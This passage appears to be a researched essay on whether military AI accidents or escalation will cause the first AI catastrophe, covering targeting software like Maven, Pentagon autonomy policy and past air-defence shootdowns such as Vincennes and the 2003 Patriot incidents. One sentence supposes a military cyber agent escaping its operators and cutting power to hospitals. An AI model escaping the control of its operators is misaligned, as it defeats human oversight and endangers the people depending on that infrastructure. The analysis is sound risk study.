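# Military AI accidents and escalation as the first AI catastrophe

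## What counts as military AI, and what would count as its first catastrophe?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise takes human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, ranking targets or steering a drone onto a tank. Some of it dates from the 1980s, when the United States fielded Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems whose rule-based software could fire at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself once an operator had switched that mode on. Newer systems learn from data, and some now include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some people expect AI's first mass-casualty disaster to come from military use, in a war or a crisis, rather than from civilian use. Testing that expectation requires knowing what the software does in an attack and what would count as it causing a disaster.

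### The kill chain

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. An army hunting a mobile missile launcher, for example, would find a possible target, identify it, approve an attack, strike, and assess the result.

Finding a target means searching drone video, satellite pictures, radar signals and intercepted radio traffic. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 with software that sorted through drone footage from the Middle East, as Klare recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Its descendant, the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, merges all these feeds into one picture of the battlefield.

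Once a possible target is found, someone has to confirm that it is, for example, a launcher and not a fuel lorry, and find out who else is nearby. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example of how this might happen with advanced AI. The software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in the area. Their only munition has a larger blast, so the software revises its damage estimate. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance of losing the target. They make the decision, but they rely on the software for both the options and the damage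 estimates.

Software may steer the weapon during the strike. A missile can fly to coordinates that someone typed in, or a drone can use terminal guidance, which steers it over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. The next step is to assess whether the strike destroyed the launcher. Klare writes that Maven can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This assessment ends one kill chain and begins the next, so a mistake, such as marking a working launcher as wreckage or the reverse, carries over into the new list.

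Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for all this. They now do it in one, largely by clicking on a screen.

### Three families of system

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information and recommends targets or courses of action while a person makes the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that 20 people using it in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command held licences by early 2026. Israel has Gospel, which reportedly proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly proposes people.

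According to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukraine's Delta system started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensor readings and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and much of its work is tracking Ukraine's own drones. Decision support need not involve targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco focus mostly on ammunition resupply and the planning of air sorties, where a software error is much less likely to kill many civilians.

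An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode fit that description, and so would a drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever it recognises as a tank. It is hard to say how many such drones exist, partly because people use the word "autonomous" loosely. The CSIS paper states in one place that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement on what the term means a critical gap.

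Early warning is the family of military AI furthest from the battlefield. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, and software helps to distinguish missiles from other hot or fast-moving objects. The output is an assessment, such as "an attack is under way", which can cause deaths only if a government acts on it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the US Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide on the use of a nuclear weapon. Such a ban would not, by itself, keep AI out of the warning systems that the human decision-maker relies on.

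### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these systems classify human control by whether a person is in, on, or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

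The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, which includes weapons with terminal guidance. It classes an on-the-loop weapon as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, even though a human can stop it. Picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a target, but telling the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not, because under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group".

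These labels describe a system's design but little of what the person in it does. An operator may have a few seconds to override an air-defence missile. An officer approving a list of targets from Maven is in the loop by definition, whether they spend an hour on each target or no time at all. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, chiefly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn also points out that more human control is not always safer. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer holds the correct angle better than they do. Measuring how well people check targeting software in practice requires experiments.

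### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its central rule is that the design of these weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who fights back, and a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request instructions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

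None of this requires a human in the loop. The directive's 2023 text sets up an approval process for weapons that select and engage targets with no further operator input, which implies that policy does not rule them out. However, a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, the military has always kept a person in the loop when it uses autonomous functions.

The gap that critics complain about comes from the directive's section on scope, which excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Maven carries no explosives, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the policy does not cover software that already shapes lethal decisions. They attribute this to a presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it only advises. The result is a bit strange, because the directive covers a weapon system that cues and prioritises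 targets but apparently not a program at headquarters that does the same for a thousand weapons.

Proposals to fix this differ. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name an accountable individual for each engagement and to require human review of every AI-generated target. CSIS would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands weapons. But its definition would still require selecting and engaging targets without a human operator, and it is not obvious that Maven would meet it, since a person approves each strike. Reclassifying Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would subject it to the testing rules but not to the senior approvals, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The House Armed Services Committee took a more direct approach in its 2027 defence bill, with a provision covering AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially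 influence" decisions about the use of force, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind whoever approves a strike, whatever decision-support software they used. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 rewrite at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the military to want weapons that work. That is some reassurance about weapons, but less about decision-support software, which the text does not cover.

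On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed rewrite would cut back testing. He asked, among other things, how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire that starts with a decision-support system's recommendation. That summer Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A separate Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But the memo did not reissue the directive,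 which the Pentagon was still citing as its policy in June.

### How bad, and how unintended?

Here, a serious military AI accident means the unintended killing of about 100 or more people, with an AI output as one of the causes.

"Unintended" follows the directive's notion of an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack. It includes cases where a commander hits the intended building but is wrong about who was inside. It excludes deliberate massacres, however much AI was used, and civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted.

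The threshold of 100 deaths is a convention, and a demanding one. The American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 killed 42 people, and NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 killed three. Both caused an international outcry, but neither would meet the threshold even if AI had been involved. The strike on a school at Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed over 170 people by Klare's count, which is enough, but it is disputed whether an AI output was among the causes. A hundred deaths scattered over a long campaign would also be enough, but quite possibly nobody would add them up.

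A crisis spiral between states is a different sort of event because the deaths come from what governments do after the first mistake. The mistake itself may kill no one, as with a false alarm or a stray drone over a border. Inadvertent escalation is the usual term for acts that widen a conflict when those responsible did not expect them to. A global catastrophe, such as a large nuclear war, would be several orders of magnitude larger still. A spiral could in principle turn a small accident into a global catastrophe, but evidence that targeting software makes mistakes does not by itself show that those mistakes start wars.

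### Three ways for AI to be a cause

The phrase "among the causes" is imprecise, which tends to confuse arguments about particular strikes. AI can contribute to an accident in at least three ways.

An AI system can be the source of the error. For example, an image classifier trained mostly on pictures of open desert might label a row of buses parked under trees as rocket launchers, even though no earlier record identified launchers there. An officer might then approve the strike, killing 120 refugees.

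AI can also pass on someone else's error while removing a check that would have caught it. For example, an old database might still list a warehouse as an ammunition store years after the army moved out and traders turned it into a covered market. Previously, an analyst would have looked at a recent photograph before proposing the building as a target. If software instead copies the entry into a finished target file with a confidence score, the officer who receives it might assume that somebody has looked. Outdated data and AI could then both be causes of a mistaken strike, even though the software added nothing false. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise.

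AI can also make possible so many attacks that some errors are almost certain. Suppose an air force strikes 20 targets a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, then buys software that is exactly as accurate but lets it strike 400 a day. (Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day.) If each strike has an independent chance *p* of being a mistake, the chance of no mistakes in *n* strikes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Before buying the software, the air force makes 1,000 strikes in 50 days, expects one mistake, and has about a 37% chance of making none. Afterward, it makes 20,000 strikes in the same period, expects 20 mistakes, and has about a two in a billion chance of making none. Even if the software halved the error rate, the air force would still expect ten mistakes.

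Most of those mistakes would kill far fewer than 100 people, so volume raises the odds of a serious accident without guaranteeing one. Volume is also the weakest of the three grounds for blaming AI, because commanders choose how many targets to strike. Anyone who blames the software has to show that commanders would have struck fewer targets without it.

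## Why expect armed forces to be where AI first kills on a large scale?

The case for expecting AI's first mass-casualty accident to happen in war has five premises. Weapons exist to kill, so an error can be lethal at once. Enemies try to make them fail. War rarely resembles the conditions in which engineers tested the software. Competition pushes rival states to deploy it early. Regulators outside the armed forces have little power to stop them.

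Many people accept most of these premises but usually use them to support a different conclusion. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, raise the alarm about these weapons because they see them as practice for governing far more capable AI, class some of them as weapons of mass destruction, and expect them to make war more likely. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, called autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* because they could set off other dangers such as nuclear war.

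Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, come closest to a claim about timing. They call autonomous weapons "a nearer-future issue" than superintelligence, because the danger requires fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. But the danger they describe is that governments will start more wars if they lose fewer soldiers in them. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons kill no more civilians than conventional war does, though they think this optimistic.

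Military AI is more likely than civilian AI to cause the first serious accident only if it causes such accidents at a higher rate. If they happen at random, at a steady rate of *m* per year from military AI and *c* per year from civilian AI, the chance that the first one is military is *m* / (*m* + *c*). Each rate is the number of errors per year multiplied by the chance that an error kills 100 people. Suppose civilian AI makes a million times as many errors. If a military error is ten million times as likely to kill 100 people, *m* is ten times *c* and the chance that the first accident is military is about 91%. If a military error is only 100,000 times as likely to do so, the chance is about 9%. Nobody has measured either ratio, so the argument has to rest on premises that are more true of armed forces than of other users of AI.

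### From one error to a hundred deaths

The premise about lethality easily passes that test. A targeting program that misidentifies a building can put a missile into it, whereas the same mistake by a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer. Most lethal errors kill only one or a few people, though, as when a drone with a grenade-sized charge dives on the wrong person. Killing 100 people by accident takes something like a heavy bomb on a crowded building, a missile fired at an airliner, or the same error repeated many times.

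Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, stressed in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that autonomous weapons can repeat their mistakes. A flawed weapon can go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software may fail in the same way at the same time. Soldiers also make mistakes, but large numbers of them seldom make the same mistake at once.

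When a heavy bomb hits a crowded building, the software behind it is more likely to be a decision-support system, which helps people identify targets. Aguirre's essay explicitly excludes such software, along with cyberweapons, so it leaves out what is arguably the easiest way for military AI to kill 100 people by accident.

Aguirre's best-known estimate is of the cost of deliberate killing. A small armed drone might cost $100 to mass-produce. If delivery doubles the cost and half of the drones succeed, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million, which Aguirre considers competitive with a nuclear strike on a city. In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000. These figures matter a great deal for terrorism and atrocities, but they are weak evidence about accidents,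 because a low cost per intended death is a poor guide to how often a weapon hits the wrong people.

Some researchers doubt the swarm scenario even as a forecast of deliberate mass killing. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They concluded that drone swarms were not likely to cause one in the near term, because production limits and cost made them uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction. They ranked the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons well above swarms as a risk, and outlined six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely.

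On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones. Ukraine now builds small drones by the million, so the point about production has probably weakened since 2023, though people still steer most of those drones. But a million deaths is ten thousand times the threshold for a serious military AI accident. One can agree with Maas and colleagues about swarms and still expect an accident that kills 100 or 200 people.

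### Enemies, unfamiliar ground and haste

Aguirre thinks designers of autonomous weapons face a dilemma. Commanders want to know in advance what a weapon will attack and when, but an enemy who can also predict this can exploit it. Designers therefore have a reason to make the weapon more flexible, which also makes it harder for its own side to predict. When both sides field such weapons, the weapons may react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

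Civilian AI also has enemies, such as fraudsters and hackers, but they rarely have a state's resources, so the premise is more true of armed forces. It is less clear how much this adds to the death toll. An enemy mostly wants a weapon to miss, and a missile that hits a plywood decoy in an empty field has failed without killing anyone. Deception can kill bystanders when the decoy stands beside an apartment block, or when a false signal sends the weapon somewhere else.

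Unfamiliar ground is a problem because of what engineers call brittleness, a sharp drop in performance when software meets conditions outside its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also describes a subtler case, in which an army trains a weapon on data from many climates, including the tropics, but tests it only in temperate Europe. As engineers adjust the software to do well in those tests, it can get worse in the tropics, and nobody would notice until the weapon was used there.

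A company can test a driverless car on the same streets where it will later carry passengers, and an army cannot rehearse its next war in the same way. This is a real difference, but it shrinks as a war goes on. Ukraine's armed forces have had years of daily combat in which to find out what works. The danger should be greatest in the opening days of a war in a new place. (The strike on the school at Minab came on the first day of the Iran war, though AI's part in it is disputed.)

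Simmons-Edler and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of testing also contributes to the race to deploy. Since nobody knows how much AI weapons will matter, governments may overestimate them to be on the safe side, invest heavily, and even look for conflicts to test them in. Aguirre observes that an arms race is very difficult to win, because a country can lose either by falling behind or by ending up, along with its rivals, in a situation that is more dangerous for everyone. In an earlier report, Founders Pledge predicted a "race to the bottom" on safety, with battlefield decisions becoming catastrophically fast, and Lerner suggests that this may already have happened in the US campaign in Iran.

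There is some evidence that armed forces are adopting AI hastily. In January 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". But Maas and colleagues expected armed forces to adopt AI slowly over the decade after they wrote. Military institutions resist new technology, their procurement rules fit badly with how software companies work, and an embarrassing accident with an early system can reduce enthusiasm for the next one. They also quoted Michael Horowitz's view that most military uses would be in areas such as logistics and training. The rapid spread of the Maven Smart System suggests that adoption went faster than they expected, at least in the United States.

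The bigger weakness is that civilian companies race too, so although racing is a good reason to expect an accident somewhere, it is a poor reason to expect the first one in the armed forces. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the definition given to the experts covered AI developers as well as states.

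### Who outside the armed forces can say no?

Civilian regulators mostly do not cover weapons. Aguirre notes that AI governance bodies such as the OECD deliberately leave out military matters because agreement is easier without them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI.

Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Russia's banned SS-20 looked identical from the outside to the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument does the equivalent for a neural network. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave the US a 5% chance of joining a treaty banning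 lethal autonomous weapons before 2031, down from 11% a year earlier.

Suppliers could still limit military use by contract, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tested how far they can do so. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

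On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon applied the label.

The government holds that a private company should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Officials later argued that they could not trust a company so hostile in the press to keep its models sound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare,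 given the harm a mistake might cause. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the department "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier who is "honest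 and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not the sort of risk the law covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree.

However the case ends, it mostly supports the premise that outsiders have little power. Anthropic could neither enforce its limit technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, still wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, wary of what it called "judicial management" of military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department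 of War*. A ban on autonomous warfare also might not cover a decision-support system in which a person approves each strike. Still, the Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard over terms it thought meaningless, unless it was defending a principle. Congress is also in a much stronger position than a supplier because it can write limits into law.

### Why a civilian disaster might come first

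Armed forces have strong reasons to want weapons that work, because a weapon that misidentifies targets can kill the people who fire it. The Pentagon also has testing and approval rules for weapons, and Maas and colleagues note that armed forces expect more robustness than is required of consumer products. These are good reasons to doubt that AI weapons will be the first AI systems to kill on a large scale, but they apply much less to decision-support systems, which fall outside the Pentagon's rules.

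Civilian AI also reaches far more people than military AI. Over a billion use it, and they ask it about medicines, symptoms and electrical wiring. Each error usually affects one household, which makes a single large disaster unlikely. But companies send the same update to all their users at once, so Scharre's worry about many weapons failing together applies equally to a popular medical assistant or a fleet of cars.

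Cyberattacks may be the strongest rival candidate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, though it added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that a physical weapon that escapes human control soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, while software that attacks power or water systems does not. But the paper is about *military* software. If an army's cyber agent escaped its operators and cut off power to hospitals, the catastrophe would still be military. If a criminal gang used AI to do this deliberately, the deaths would be neither military nor, in the ordinary sense, accidental.

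The deadliest known civilian accidents involving software that learns from data have each killed far fewer than 100 people. An Uber test car killed one pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, crashes involving driver-assistance software typically kill a few people at most, and plaintiffs have blamed chatbots for individual suicides. Such deaths may well add up to more than 100 over the years, and ignoring them would be inconsistent, since scattered deaths in a military campaign count towards the threshold. The comparison also depends on what counts as AI. The rule-based software in Patriot and Aegis counts as military AI, so MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, arguably counts as civilian AI. Faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two airliners, and the crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. On that broad definition, civilian AI passed the threshold years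 ago, though an older military accident may have passed it first.

This trouble with definitions affects the whole argument. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that the term lumps together military systems with quite different limits and ways of failing, and that debates would go better without it. The five premises seem to draw their support from different systems. Small drones are the clearest example of the race to deploy, but each one kills few people. Software like Maven can contribute to very large mistakes, but a person is supposed to check its output. Long-range air defences can destroy an airliner, but armed forces have had decades to learn how they fail. The argument is stronger for any system to which most of the premises apply at once, and the best candidate is probably decision support at the start of a fast air campaign.

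### What forecasters expect

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues in late 2025 placed "weapons and cyberattacks" among the five most severe AI risks for the following five years. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it above 10%, even if governments and companies take practical steps to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a costly cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so an army that bombs a school by mistake would fit it badly. An accident with a few hundred deaths would also rank only as "severe".

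Metaculus has a question that sounds more relevant: *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* The community's forecast was 68% in November 2024 and 80% in October 2025. Founders Pledge reported the most recent figure, 75%, in 2026. That is high for an event of this kind, but only about 60 people had contributed in October 2025. The question excludes wars, where the deaths would occur according to the "military first" argument. It also counts deliberate killings, such as those by terrorists or a police state. There is some reason for caution about the forecast, because an earlier Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025 resolved "no" in January 2025.

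Another Metaculus question is about when a member of the G-20 group of large economies will field lethal AI weapons that are "fully-autonomous, no human-in-the-loop". In 2025 the median answer from 17 forecasters was the spring of 2031, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2029 to 2037. According to some accounts of the war in Ukraine, this had already happened by 2026, so the forecasters were presumably using a strict definition. The date also has little bearing on accidents with decision-support systems, which armed forces already use daily with a human in the loop.

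## What went wrong when earlier automated air defences misidentified aircraft?

Engineers hand-wrote the rules that older air defences like Patriot use to classify objects on radar, such as the speeds and heights at which an object counts as a missile. Accidents involving these systems are probably the best record of how a person and an automatic classifier can together kill the wrong people.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

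Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They queried it with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but they got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

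An RAF board of inquiry identified most of the causes, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out. The battery's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that might not have shown in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. If they had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

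US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and tracking up to 50 objects at the time. The RAF board considered them fully trained, but found that their training had covered recognising generic threats and not spotting false alarms.

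Eleven days later, near Karbala, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to headquarters, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The reports seemed to corroborate each other, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The pilot died. Agreement between two batteries that use the same classification rules is weak evidence. If each misclassified one jet in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong about the same jet only one time in a million, but when the same flight path fools both, their agreement adds almost nothing.

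US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the Army Research Laboratory. The rate per flight was far lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about 20,000 for each shootdown. Iraq fired so few missiles that even this tiny error rate produced nearly a fifth of the engagements. If it had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2%. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the board's task force judged it a poor match for conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying.

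Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but that developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. Trainers drilled crews in routines and taught them to trust the system without question. Hawley calls the result automation bias but is reluctant to blame the operators, who did much as the Army had taught them.

### Iran Air 655 and the display that the crew misread

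On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled half-hour trip to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Writers often cite the case, in contrast to Patriot, as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification.

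Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis's sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to judge that themselves. The crew contradicted the data on one important point. The Airbus was climbing, but in about the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

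Other errors came from the way people and equipment worked together. The crew thought they were facing an Iranian F-14 fighter because an operator had picked up a military IFF code. The operator had pointed the IFF query at the airfield, and the query zone did not follow the Airbus unless someone moved it by hand. According to the Navy historian Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, the code most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. A sailor checked the timetable for a civilian flight but missed the Airbus's listing, partly because the room was dark, the flight was 27 minutes late and Dubai was in another time zone.

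The 1988 investigators could not explain the belief that the plane was descending. Cox's explanation is that the captain asked about the Airbus by its old track number, 4474, and was correctly told that the aircraft with that number was descending. Aegis had by then matched the Airbus to a track from another ship, the frigate USS Sides, under the number 4131, and had given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier.

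The captain of the frigate Sides had worked out that the contact was an airliner because it was climbing, emitted no fighter radar signals, and did not react when his ship aimed its missile radar at it. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes better information than he had. His excessive trust in the system therefore contributed to an accident that people cite as an example of too little trust in the machine.

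A rule that crews must trust the display would have corrected the altitude error on the Vincennes but would not have helped the Tornado. Requiring crews to doubt the display might have saved the Tornado, but it would also leave a battery exposed to real missiles. Doubt did help in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a false missile warning. Crowe doubted that the crew's mistakes on the Vincennes were decisive. The captain had less than five minutes to act, and an unknown aircraft from a partly military airfield was heading for his ship and not answering his warnings. However, the Vincennes was in that position because it had chased the speedboats into Iranian waters against standing orders.

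If Cox is right about the track numbers, an Aegis output helped cause 290 unintended deaths. The first serious military AI accident would then have happened in 1988, three decades before the 737 MAX crashes, if AI is defined broadly enough to include rule-based air defences. It is a fairly weak precedent, because the crew were not relying on a machine's judgement of what the aircraft was.

### Flights 752 and 8243

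On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles. It expected retaliation but had left its airspace open to airliners. For three days Iran denied shooting the plane down, and then it admitted it.

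Why the crew fired is in dispute. Iranian investigators said that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees and a departing airliner looked like an incoming threat. They said the operator then fired without permission after failing to get a message through to commanders. In 2021 a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but complained that Iran had not backed up its account. The same year, in a civil case that Iran did not contest, an Ontario judge ruled that the shootdown was probably an intentional act of terrorism. If Iran's account is true, the radar may have worked perfectly and still given the operator a wrong bearing, because it was misaligned with north.

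Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024 when its controls were damaged. Russian air defences were fighting off Ukrainian drones at the time. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakh investigators found holes in the fuselage and pieces of foreign metal. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded a few metres from the plane, and blamed a Ukrainian drone and technical failures in the air defences. He did not say what had failed. The case is weak evidence about automation because the fault could have been in a radar or a classifier, or an officer could have mistaken the airliner for a drone.

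### The Red Sea and the Iran war

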